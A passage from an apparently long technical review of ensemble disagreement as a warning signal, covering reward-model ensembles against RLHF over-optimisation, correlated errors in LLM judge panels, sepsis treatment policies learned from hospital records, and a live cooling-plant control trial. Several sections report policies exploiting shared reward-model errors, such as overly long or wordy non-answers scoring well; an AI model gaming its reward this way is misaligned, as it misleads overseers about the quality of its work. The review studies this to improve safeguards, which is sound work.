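Eisenstein and colleagues tested the suspicion about shared pretraining directly. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in a random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. Eisenstein and colleagues then fine-tuned each model five times per task, also with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a dialogue, and writing summaries that were factually consistent with their source.

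On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they agreed with people's preferences between Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak. A developer who checks reward models only on ordinary test data would therefore miss most of these differences.

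Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models pretrained separately with ensembles of five that shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds beat single reward models, and the separately pretrained ensembles did better. This supports Gleave and Irving's explanation, though pretraining five models takes far more compute than fine-tuning one model five times. Using the minimum of the ensemble's scores did worse than using the mean, the median or the mean minus one standard deviation.

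Some failures persisted even when the ensemble members had different pretraining. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and the dialogue assistant overused formulaic answer formats. In one example, every reward model gave a positive score to a wordy reply that did not answer the question. Disagreement cannot reveal these errors because the members share them. The errors probably come from the training examples that all the members learned from, in which case different pretraining wouldn't remove them.

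The measurements of quality have a similar weakness, because one evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same data as the ensemble and could make the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a second evaluator, a general language model not trained on that data.

### Five judges and 32 candidate answers

A gold model is unnecessary when answers can be checked exactly. In 2026, Afrin and Shihab tested their analysis of shared error on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 candidate solutions to each of 320 problems. Five reward models judged the solutions, and Afrin and Shihab evaluated all 31 possible panels of these models. They kept 120 problems for the final test.

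Score inflation here is how much the selected answer's score overstates its quality, after removing any constant offset for the problem. Using all five judges instead of one reduced it by 0.107 on average (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139). The share of selected answers that were correct rose by only 0.028 (interval 0.003 to 0.058), or about three more correct answers in 120, and the interval barely excludes zero.

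The next table shows the five-judge panel's results as counts. At least one of the 32 candidate solutions was correct for 44 of the 120 test problems.

| Rule | Correct answers selected |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, chosen on other data | 9 |
| CARE, which models influences common to the judges | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty on disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on how the judges' errors vary together | 13 |

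The best rules beat the plain mean by one problem, which is no evidence of a difference. All the rules missed most of the correct solutions. Only the rule based on how the errors vary together did no worse than the plain mean on score inflation.

The study's small scale limits its conclusions. It covers one task and one source of answers. The language model solved only about 3% of the problems, so correct candidates were scarce, and a stronger model might make quite different mistakes for the judges to detect. Afrin and Shihab also used 80 problems to try to certify a limit on the error. The certified limit was valid but too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a precise one would need about 100,000 pairs of answers.

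An earlier audit by the same researchers measured quality with a reward model from another family. Using a particular panel of four judges instead of one reduced how much the selected answer was overrated by 33% for one language model and 46% for another. The loss in quality relative to the best candidate fell by only 10% and 16%. By the formula for effective ensemble size, the four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. These figures depend heavily on the measure of quality. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside evaluators and found that the rank correlation between the evaluators' scores was 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the two tended to prefer opposite answers.

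### How many independent votes a panel contains

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether judges from different companies make independent errors, using nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stronger models have since replaced these. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators.

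The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine were worth

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}=2.18$$

independent votes. Five judges were already worth 1.96, and at this correlation no number of judges could exceed 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had made their errors independently, with the same individual accuracy on easy and hard pairs, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of language problems, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

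All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 pairs, and that verdict was right 90.9% of the time. Kohli's figures imply that the majority was right on only about 63% of the remaining pairs. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning, but about one in eleven unanimous verdicts was still wrong, whereas almost none would be if the judges' errors were independent.

Kohli's test may overstate the number of real errors, because it was designed to include many pairs on which people disagreed, and a judge that agreed with a reasonable minority was counted as wrong. But a test on preferences between two answers, which is closer to what a reward model does, also gave only 2.0 effective votes.

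### Training with uncertain rewards

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, use disagreement to control how far the policy may move, instead of subtracting it from the score. For an answer $y$ to prompt $x$, their version of PPO maximises

$$\bar R(x,y)-\sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance among the reward models, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Ordinary PPO has a 1 in place of $\sigma^2$ in their comparison. The new version makes it costly to raise the probability of a disputed answer and cheap to raise that of an undisputed one.

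Ten reward models were trained and used to fine-tune GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 80 times each with the new method and with ordinary PPO. A larger reward model scored the results. The policy ended up worse than the starting model in 5% of runs with the new method and 29% with PPO. The average reward was 0.34 with the new method and 0.31 with PPO, which is not a significant difference. The new method is therefore attractive to a cautious developer, because it reduces the risk of making the model worse without lowering the average reward.

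The comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction in risk came from penalizing disputed answers more than others. If $\sigma^2$ is usually above 1, the new method also penalizes changes more heavily overall, and a uniformly stronger penalty might reduce the risk too. This is a particular concern in the six other experiments, where the variance came from a range of scores that a language model gave each answer, not from an ensemble. A range 20 points wide has a variance of 33, so the penalty is 33 times the ordinary one. In those experiments the risk fell by 5 to 29 percentage points. A fair control would be ordinary PPO with its penalty raised to the same average strength.

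*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, which uses an ensemble of policies. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, by making the preferred answers more probable relative to the starting model. PEPO splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one policy on each. Apart from a correction factor for each policy, PEPO gives each answer the lowest probability that any policy gives it, then rescales the results to add up to one. If three policies give an answer probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.01, its weight before rescaling is 0.01.

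In the experiments, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's rose and stayed up. The table gives each method's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated benchmark, at its best point in training. The other two methods in the table also aim to prevent over-optimisation.

| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
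|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

These are sizeable gains, but the proof behind PEPO doesn't cover the system that produced them. The proof applies to a finite list of prompts and answers, and the number of policies it requires grows with the length of the list. With 1,000 prompts, 1,000 possible answers and 95% confidence, it requires 84 policies. The experiments used only two or three, and with the two 7-billion-parameter models, larger ensembles did worse because each policy had less data. The experiments also applied the minimum one word fragment at a time, because the exact method, which generates whole answers and rejects many of them, was slower. In the only comparison of the two methods, the exact one had a higher win rate.

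### A claim that pessimism backfires

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, claim that conservative training on recorded preferences makes a language model exploit reward models more when it later trains on new answers. If true, this is a serious objection to cautious offline training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three levels of conservatism, with higher levels keeping the model closer to its starting point. They then trained each version on mathematics problems to raise its mean score from three reward models, and tracked its true accuracy. Their measure of damage was 31.1 at the lowest level of conservatism, 43.0 at the middle and 145.8 at the highest.

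The design does not support the claim. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation with $p<0.05$, but they report only one run at each of the three levels. Three unrelated numbers would come out in increasing order one time in six, so three points cannot give $p<0.05$.

The measure of damage is also unreliable. It divides the reward models' score and the true accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the accuracy result from the score result, and adds up only the positive gaps. Exploitation should produce positive gaps, because the score would grow faster than the accuracy. But the gaps were mostly negative, and Sahoo and colleagues wrongly read this as evidence that the reward models overestimated the answers. In the least conservative run, the gap reached about −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero could explain this, because the calculation would then divide later accuracies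 by a constant of about 0.0000001, turning 36% into roughly 3 million. In that case, solving more problems would make the gap negative, and the run would get a low damage figure whether or not exploitation occurred.

The runs also differed in their later training, where the penalty for moving away from the new starting point was proportional to the level of conservatism. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the offline phase from that of the later penalty.

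The evidence for the proposed mechanism is also weak. Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservative training makes the answers less varied, which leads the policy into regions where the reward models are unreliable. But their measure of variety, the entropy of the model's word choices, was almost the same at all three levels of conservatism, between 0.81 and 0.82. The proof in their appendix shows entropy rising with conservatism or staying level, while their argument depends on it falling. The more conservative policies' answers were also closer to the reward models' training data. Disagreement among the reward models did rise with conservatism, from 1.80 to 2.09, but with one run per level this could easily be chance.

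Conservatism in this experiment meant staying close to the starting model. The later training maximised the mean of the three reward models without penalising disagreement among them, so even if the result were sound, it would not be evidence against the cautious rules that Coste and colleagues tested.

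## Treatment recommendations learned from patient records

Models trained on hospital records to recommend treatments also need a warning signal for doubtful recommendations, but it is very hard to test whether the signal works.

Much of this research concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) cites a World Health Organization estimate of 11 million sepsis-related deaths in 2017. Doctors try to keep up the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow blood vessels). Too much of either does harm, and experts still disagree about the doses.

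Most of the studies below use MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They divide each stay into blocks of one or four hours and treat the doses in each block as one action. A common scheme has five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, which gives 25 possible actions. The reward usually depends mainly on whether the patient survived.

### Estimating the value of treatments nobody gave

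When a model estimates the outcome of a dose that nobody gave, researchers have no real outcome to compare the estimate with. They therefore can't measure its error and correlate that error with the ensemble's disagreement, as they did for simulated robots.

They instead estimate how well a whole policy would have done had it been in charge, which is called off-policy evaluation. The basic method, importance sampling, reweights the recorded patients to resemble patients treated by the new policy. Each patient's weight is

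$$w=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy's probability of giving the recorded dose and $b$ is the clinicians' probability of giving it. Suppose clinicians gave dose A to 80% of similar patients and dose B to 20%, and the new policy always gives B. With only one decision, each patient who got B has a weight of 5 and each patient who got A has a weight of 0. The average weighted outcome then estimates the new policy's value.

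The method fails when recommended and recorded treatments rarely overlap. The weight is a product over the whole stay, so if a policy recommends exactly one dose at each decision, a single disagreement with the clinicians reduces the weight to zero. If such a policy agreed with them on 95% of hourly decisions, independently each hour, it would match the full 72-hour record of only 2.5% of patients. A model can improve on current practice only where it differs from the clinicians, but *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply to critics of a well-known sepsis model, accepts that little can be inferred in those cases.

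A common measure of overlap is the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals the number of patients if all the weights are equal, and 1 if a single patient has all the weight. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) considers only policies with an effective sample size of at least 200. Hospitals don't record the clinicians' probabilities, so the paper estimates them from the 100 most similar recorded situations.

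Doubly robust estimators add a value model. For a single decision, the estimate is

$$\hat V(s)+\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}\big(r-\hat Q(s,a)\big),$$

where $\hat V$ is the model's estimate of the new policy's value and $\hat Q$ its estimate for the recorded dose. The second term uses the actual outcome to correct the model. The result is right on average if either the value model or the clinicians' probabilities are right. But if the new policy would never have given the recorded dose, the correction is zero and only the model's extrapolation remains. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) reports this problem. Its learned policy had a higher estimated value than the clinicians, but the estimate often rested on the value model alone.

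Off-policy evaluation can even favour a dangerous policy. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control of sepsis treatment*, give the example of a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Suppose 80 mildly ill patients got no treatment and 79 survived, while 20 critically ill patients got treatment and 10 survived. The no-treatment policy matches only the records of the mildly ill patients, so an estimate that divides by the total weight gives it a survival rate of 99%, compared with the clinicians' actual rate of 89%. The estimate leaves out the critically ill patients, who would probably die under this policy.

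Nanayakkara and colleagues also cite *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) for the argument that these methods can fail to distinguish obviously good sepsis policies from obviously bad ones.

### Retraining changes the recommendation

If a model's recommendations depend on the random numbers used in training, the records probably don't determine the best treatment. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) tested for this dependence in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* by repeatedly training the same kind of value model on the records of 7,956 sepsis patients, changing only the random starting weights.

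The resulting policies recommended similar amounts of fluid but quite different amounts of vasopressor. Their estimated values were similar, so off-policy evaluation gave no good reason to prefer any of them. The recommendations varied even more when the reward depended on long-term results instead of the immediate change in a patient's predicted risk of death.

Lu, Shahn and colleagues compared how often each policy recommended each of the 25 actions across all patients. Policies with different totals must disagree about some patients. The comparison probably understates the disagreement, though, because policies with identical totals could still disagree about every patient.

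Other reasonable choices also changed the recommendations. Using four-hour blocks instead of one-hour blocks made the policy recommend vasopressors 40% more often. When the patient's description left out earlier treatments, the policy recommended vasopressors at every step, which Lu, Shahn and colleagues call obviously harmful. Three earlier sepsis studies had left this information out. In an ensemble that varies only the random start, every member would share such a mistake.

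The large differences between the models and the physicians persisted when the models were retrained from different random starts. For patients with mild organ failure, two versions of the model recommended vasopressors five to seven times as often as physicians gave them. For the sickest patients, the models rarely recommended the maximum doses that physicians commonly gave. Agreement between retrained models is therefore weak evidence that a recommendation is safe.

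Lu, Shahn and colleagues still suggest looking for situations in which policies trained under many different settings agree, then having clinicians and epidemiologists examine the recommendations. This is a sensible use of an ensemble because varying the settings can expose errors that varying the random start can't, and the final judgement rests on evidence other than the policies' agreement.

### Twenty-five networks and an uncertainty penalty

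Nanayakkara and colleagues describe their system as the first to quantify epistemic uncertainty in reinforcement learning for sepsis. Every hour, it chooses one of nine actions, which combine three levels of fluid with three levels of vasopressor. A model of the circulation helps infer quantities that were not measured directly, such as blood vessel resistance.

Each value network predicts a probability distribution over the total future reward, in which survival counts 15 and death −15. A main network is trained on all the data, and 25 others are each trained on a bootstrap sample much smaller than the full training set. The uncertainty $u(s,a)$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each of these 25 networks' predicted distributions and a reference distribution, which can be the ensemble's combined prediction or the main network's. It therefore reflects differences across the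 whole distribution, including the mean.

The system scores each action by

$$\beta\,\text{softmax}(Q)(s,a)+(1-\beta)\,G(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a).$$

The softmax converts the nine value estimates into positive numbers that add up to one. $G$ is the estimated probability that a clinician would choose the action. The user sets $\beta$, the weight on the value estimates relative to clinicians' habits, and $\lambda$, the penalty on uncertainty.

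Suppose a vasopressor has a softmax value of 0.5, a clinician probability of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.3, while the figures for fluid are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. With $\beta=0.8$ and no uncertainty penalty, the vasopressor scores higher, at 0.44 to 0.42. Adding a penalty with $\lambda=0.5$ reverses the order, giving fluid 0.37 and the vasopressor 0.29. Nanayakkara and colleagues show similar changes for two real patients, one who died and one who survived, but the paper's main results don't include the number of recommendations the penalty changed across the cohort.

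Uncertainty was higher on average for patients who died than for survivors. It rose as death approached and fell as survivors neared discharge. It was also higher for patient states with few similar records, as expected if it reflects a lack of data.

Both checks are encouraging but indirect. States close to death are rare and dangerous, but neither property shows that the value estimates there are wrong. The check against data density averaged the uncertainty over all nine actions, so it shows that the signal detects unusual patients, but not that it identifies the unsupported dose for an otherwise ordinary patient, as the penalty requires. Using small bootstrap samples probably inflates the spread too, since networks trained on less data differ more.

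The 25 networks agreed strongly on one controversial recommendation, which was to give vasopressors to patients near death. A version that required a set share of the networks to agree gave similar results. Clinicians gave these patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time on average, and much less often in the last ten hours. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that families often decide to stop aggressive treatment and that the training data didn't record these decisions. The networks could therefore have learned that withholding vasopressors leads to death, even though for some patients the decision to let them die came first. The networks would share this error, so more bootstrap samples of the same records would not expose it.

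The paper makes no claim that its policy would improve patients' outcomes.

### A language model proposes and value models choose

R-LLMC, from Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, uses disagreement as a filter. At each four-hour decision it works as follows:

1. A language model with 4 billion parameters reads the patient's current measurements as text. It has learned to imitate clinicians' recorded doses, and it gives a probability to each of the 25 actions.
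2. The system draws eight candidates from these probabilities. Some are repeats, so there are between four and five different actions on average.
3. Three value networks score the candidates. Each network has two output heads that estimate the value of every action. The system averages the first heads across the three networks and does the same for the second heads. The lower of the two averages is the candidate's value, and the gap between them is its disagreement.
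4. The system passes over candidates whose gap exceeds a threshold, set so that 75% of recorded actions in separate validation data fall below it. If no candidate passes, all of them stay in.
5. It recommends the remaining candidate with the highest value. Another language model then writes an explanation, which cannot affect the choice.

Taking averages in step 3 discards much of the information in the ensemble. Suppose the first heads of the three networks score a dose at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the second heads score it at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Both averages are 0.5, so the gap is zero and the dose passes the filter, even though the heads differ by 0.8 in two of the three networks. Pei and colleagues warn that the gap is only a signal for ranking candidates, not the variance of the ensemble, a calibrated uncertainty or the probability that a treatment is safe.

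The design does make off-policy evaluation easier, because the system's probability of recommending each action has an exact formula. Let $F(a)$ be the language model's total probability for action $a$ and every action ranked below it, and let $F^-(a)$ be the total for the lower-ranked actions alone. The best of $N$ candidates is $a$ with probability

$$F(a)^N-F^-(a)^N.$$

This is the chance that no candidate ranks above $a$, minus the chance that all of them rank below it. If the language model gives the top-ranked action a probability of 0.1, the system recommends it with probability $1-0.9^8$, or 57%. The system never recommends an action to which the language model gives zero probability, however highly the value networks rate it.

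### What the estimated gain is worth

On 500 MIMIC-III patients kept out of training, the doubly robust estimate was 0.881 for R-LLMC and 0.667 for a model of the clinicians' behaviour. The difference was 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). Fitted Q evaluation, which trains a value model to evaluate each finished policy, gave 0.685 for R-LLMC and 0.567 for the clinician model.

The size of the estimated gain, 0.214, is a reason to doubt it. Survival counts as 1 and death as −1, with a small discount for time, so preventing a death adds a little less than 2. The gain would therefore require roughly 11 or 12 more survivors per 100 patients, but only about 15 per 100 died. Pei and colleagues rightly say that the estimates are not changes in mortality.

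The overlap was also extremely poor, with an effective sample size of 1.9 out of 500 and one patient holding two thirds of the total weight. The calculation limits each decision's probability ratio to between 1/20 and 20, and 47% of the ratios hit a limit. The interval of 0.091 to 0.300 comes from resampling the patients while keeping every trained model fixed, so it excludes variation from retraining, which Lu, Shahn and colleagues found in their own models.

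The same estimator produced some plainly wrong values. It valued random treatment at −1.498, although the lowest possible value is −1. It valued the language model's own proposals, which imitate clinicians, at −0.108, with an interval from −0.367 to 1.411. Because the estimator can't reliably evaluate a policy that imitates clinicians, its results are weak evidence that another policy beats them. Fitted Q evaluation gave more plausible figures, but it extrapolates from the same kind of records as the value networks that chose the treatments. The doubly robust estimate also relies on fitted Q evaluation's predictions, so the two methods could share an error.

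Pei and colleagues tested the effect of removing the disagreement filter with three different models proposing doses: the original language model, a larger language model, and a small numerical network.

| Source of proposals | Doubly robust, no filter | Doubly robust, filter | Fitted Q, no filter | Fitted Q, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 4 billion parameters | 1.022 (0.821 to 1.195) | 0.881 (0.762 to 0.968) | 0.678 | 0.685 |
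| Language model, 14 billion parameters | 0.857 (0.099 to 1.081) | 0.892 (0.760 to 0.985) | 0.699 | 0.722 |
| Numerical network | 0.887 (0.760 to 1.002) | 0.880 (0.788 to 0.999) | 0.769 | 0.711 |

The filter had no consistent effect on estimated value. It narrowed the doubly robust interval in all three cases, most with the larger language model, and brought the impossible estimate of 1.022 into the valid range. A narrower interval makes the policy easier to evaluate, but it doesn't show that the rejected doses were worse for patients. Pei and colleagues conclude much the same and describe the filter as a conservative option, not a source of value. Most of the estimated gain came from ranking the candidates by value.

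They also tried the system on 571 patients at Peking University Third Hospital, where 34% of patients died. They kept the language model unchanged, retrained the value networks on local records, and chose only the vasopressor level. To ensure enough overlap, they mixed each policy with the local clinicians' estimated behaviour before evaluating it. The estimated gain over clinicians fell to 0.058, and its interval, from −0.043 to 0.172, included zero. Random treatment, mixed with clinicians' behaviour in the same way, had the same estimated value as the clinicians' treatment, 0.330. So even with better overlap, this estimator could not show that the clinicians' choices were better than partly random ones.

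### When doing nothing is also a risk

Sepsis care has no obvious safe fallback for a filter, since withholding treatment can kill. In *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment*, Kumar, Saran and colleagues (2026) combine a policy trained by reinforcement learning with two models that predict treatments from the patient's data. If either model gives fluids or vasopressors a probability above a threshold, the system overrides the policy and recommends that treatment. They call this rule, which makes treatment more likely, "conservative".

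This rule doesn't measure disagreement. If one predictor assigns fluids a probability of 0.9 and the other assigns 0.1, a threshold of 0.8 leads to the same recommendation as if both had assigned 0.9. The rule makes missing a needed treatment less likely but giving an unnecessary one more likely. Whether that is cautious depends on which mistake is worse for the patient.

### Abstaining where good policies disagree

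A system can also leave the decision to a clinician. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for this approach in a simpler problem, with two treatments and one decision per patient.

The method splits the records in half. On the first half, it finds the policy with the highest estimated value within a fixed class, such as small decision trees, and keeps every other policy that does nearly as well. It turns each of these into an abstaining policy, which gives no recommendation wherever the original disagrees with the best one. It then uses the second half to choose among the abstaining policies.

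When the policy abstains, it receives the average outcome of the two treatments plus a bonus $p$. This makes sense if the person who takes over does better than a coin flip by at least $p$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the abstaining policy's value, bonus included, falls short of the best policy in the class by at most a constant times

$$\frac{d\log(n/d)+\log(1/\delta)}{p\,n\,\kappa^2},$$

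where $n$ is the number of patients, $d$ measures the complexity of the class, and $\kappa$ is the lowest probability with which any kind of patient received either treatment. Doubling the number of patients roughly halves the bound. Without the bonus, the bound shrinks only with the square root of $n$. The improvement therefore depends on having a competent person to take over.

The guarantee also depends on overlap. If $\kappa$ falls from 10% to 1%, the bound becomes 100 times larger. The guarantee requires the records to contain everything that influenced the choice of treatment and the outcome. Nanayakkara and colleagues' data would violate this requirement because family decisions are missing. When the clinicians' treatment probabilities are unknown, as they are in hospital records, a doubly robust version of the method adds a term for errors in estimating them.

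Sawarni and colleagues tested a related method on artificial data. It uses an existing policy wherever the learned one abstains, and adopts the combined policy only if a statistical test on separate data shows an improvement. Across more than 2,000 repetitions, it adopted a worse policy at most 5% of the time, as intended. With at least 1,000 records, it found improvements more often than the alternatives, but with 500 or fewer, a simpler method that never abstains did better. None of the tests involved patients or a series of decisions.

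### Offering a set of treatments

When there are more than two treatments, a system can rule out some and let the clinician choose among the rest. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to build the set of remaining treatments.

The greatest lower bound method calculates a confidence interval for each treatment's average outcome in patients like the current one. It finds the highest lower limit and keeps every treatment whose upper limit is at least that high. If the intervals for survival are 70–80% for treatment A, 66–76% for B and 50–60% for C, the set contains A and B. The best treatment can drop out only if its own interval is too low or the interval with the highest lower limit is too high. With valid 90% intervals, the set therefore contains a best treatment with at least 90% probability for every kind of patient. Valid intervals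 are hard to get, and the method also requires overlap and no hidden influences on treatment.

The conformal method starts with another algorithm's guess at the best treatment for each patient in a calibration set. It measures how far the predicted outcome of each guess falls short of the best alternative, and sets a threshold that about 90% of these shortfalls stay below. The set for a new patient contains every treatment whose shortfall is no larger than the threshold. If the guesses are often wrong, the set may miss the best treatment more than 10% of the time. Replacing a fraction $r$ of the guesses with random treatments makes the sets larger, and under further assumptions a large enough $r$ guarantees that they miss the best treatment at most 10% of the time. But the $r$ needed depends on unobservable quantities.

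In an artificial test with four treatments, treatments 1 and 2 were equally good for some patients, and treatment 3 was best for the others.

| Method | Average size of set | Set contains a best treatment | Set is exactly {1, 2} when both are best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest lower bound, linear model | 1.62 | 97% | 81% |
| Greatest lower bound, random forest | 2.64 | 100% | 31% |
| Strong single-treatment policy | 1 | 96% | 0% |
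| Conformal, strong policy, $r=0.1$ | 1.63 | 98% | 84% |
| Weak single-treatment policy | 1 | 35% | 0% |
| Conformal, weak policy, $r=0$ | 3.45 | 100% | 0% |

The sets in the last row met their guarantee but were nearly useless, because they included almost all four treatments on average. The other rows are more promising. When two treatments were equally good, the better sets usually showed it, which a single recommendation can't do. But a large set, like a split vote, can mean either that the treatments are equally good or that there is too little data to tell them apart, so a clinician would also need to see the intervals.

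The value of a set of treatments also depends on which one the clinician picks. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues calculate this value for a random pick and for a pick that follows past practice. The value for a random pick is a lower limit if clinicians choose better than chance.

The methods were applied to two medical datasets, neither of them about sepsis. The first contained 32,480 accident records, and the decision was whether to give a massive blood transfusion. The chosen method left this decision open for 15% of new patients, and estimated survival under every method was close to that under the clinicians' decisions. The second contained 18,538 cycles of fertility treatment, and for most patients the recommended set included several hormone doses. Reducing $r$ removed high doses and kept the middle ones, which could help a doctor choose the lowest effective dose. These results show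 that the sets can be practical, but they don't show that using them improves patients' outcomes.

### Trials with patients

No prospective trial appears to have tested a disagreement signal for sepsis treatment. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review from June 2026, says treatment policies learned from records need prospective evaluation before use, and Pei and colleagues say the same about R-LLMC.

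Two studies of the AI Clinician, which recommends fluid and vasopressor doses, come closest to testing whether ensemble disagreement identifies bad recommendations, but neither sets out to do so. Both concern the safety or use of the system's recommendations. In the first, according to the trial listing on Syfrah, off-duty intensive-care clinicians reviewed its recommendations for batches of de-identified patient data. In the second, listed in Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, the system runs in real time in intensive care.

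A study in which patients never receive the recommended dose could show whether clinicians object more often when the models disagree with each other, but not whether the clinicians or the models were right, because the outcome of the recommended dose would be unknown. That would require a trial in which some patients receive the recommended treatment and researchers record the disagreement before anyone knows the result.

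## Live tests on cooling plants and robots

A bad decision at a cooling plant usually wastes some energy or leaves a building too warm for a while, so engineers can let a learned policy control a real plant. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live tests at two sites. One plant cooled several university buildings, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. DeepMind and Google developed the learning system, and Trane, which makes building controls, supplied the rule-based controllers used for comparison.

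The plants chill water, which then cools the buildings' air. Every five minutes the system could change up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. It had to use as little energy as possible while keeping 24 measured quantities within limits. Google had already cooled its data centres with a similar algorithm, which Gamble and Gao described in 2018. Demand for cooling varies more in these buildings than in a data centre, and the newer system also controlled several chillers (the machines that remove heat from the water) and had to stay within many more limits.

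### Choosing among 100,000 settings

The ensemble has ten neural networks, each trained from a different random start and with the data in a different order. For any combination of settings, each network predicts the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 quantities will reach. The networks are trained on recorded outcomes, not on their own estimates, so an overrated action can't inflate the estimates for earlier steps, as it can in most of the methods described so far.

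At each decision the system works as follows:

1. It generates about 100,000 combinations of settings that obey fixed rules about the settings themselves.
2. It discards a combination if, for any of the 24 quantities, $\mu_c+\alpha\sigma_c$ exceeds the limit. Here $\mu_c$ is the mean prediction and $\sigma_c$ is the spread. (For a lower limit, the signs reverse.)
3. In 95% of decisions, it picks the remaining combination with the lowest $\mu_E+\alpha\sigma_E$, where $E$ stands for energy use.
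4. In the other 5% it explores. It picks at random from the remaining combinations, favouring those with a low $\mu_E-\alpha\sigma_E$, so a large spread now counts in a combination's favour.

The multiplier $\alpha$ was 1. The next table uses invented numbers, with an upper limit of 45°F on the temperature of the water supply.

| Combination | Peak temperature | Spread | Sum | Power (kW) | Spread | Sum |
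|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2 | 0.5 | 44.7 | 300 | 10 | 310 |
| B | 44.6 | 0.6 | 45.2 | 280 | 5 | 285 |
| C | 43.5 | 0.3 | 43.8 | 295 | 25 | 320 |

B needs the least power and its mean temperature is within the limit, but the filter discards it because its temperature with the spread added, 45.2, is too high. C has a lower mean power than A, but a higher power once the spread is added, so the system picks A. If the system is exploring, it is more likely to pick C, whose power use might be as low as 270.

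A margin of one spread is small. If errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to the spread, a combination that only just passed the filter would still break that limit about 16% of the time. For 100,000 candidates, the earlier bound on how much a search overrates its choice is 4.8 standard deviations, although the real figure is probably much lower because similar settings have similar errors.

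### Savings and broken limits

The learned system and the existing controller alternated daily for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after every handover. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand, then averaged the differences, weighted by how common each set of conditions was. The learned system used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned the existing controllers beforehand, so the savings might be larger at an ordinary plant. The savings were smallest in hot weather with high demand, when the equipment runs near its maximum and there is little room to optimise.

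The system broke some limits. Luo and colleagues report that during one of the two trials, it met each limit most of the time, about as often as the existing controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the engineers revised these with Trane.

The engineers also had to intervene when the limits conflicted and the filter left no settings at all, and when the learned system's limits ruled out sensible choices made by the existing controller. They wrote separate rules for the number of chillers because a chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, and networks that predict only 15 minutes ahead can't account for that.

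The building's control system checked each recommendation and could change it before it reached the equipment. The old controller took over automatically if the learned system broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or produced no recommendation, and staff could switch back to the old controller at any time. Only a person could then return control to the learned system. With these safeguards in place, the absence of serious trouble is weak evidence that the ensemble worked.

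### A mistake that ten networks can share

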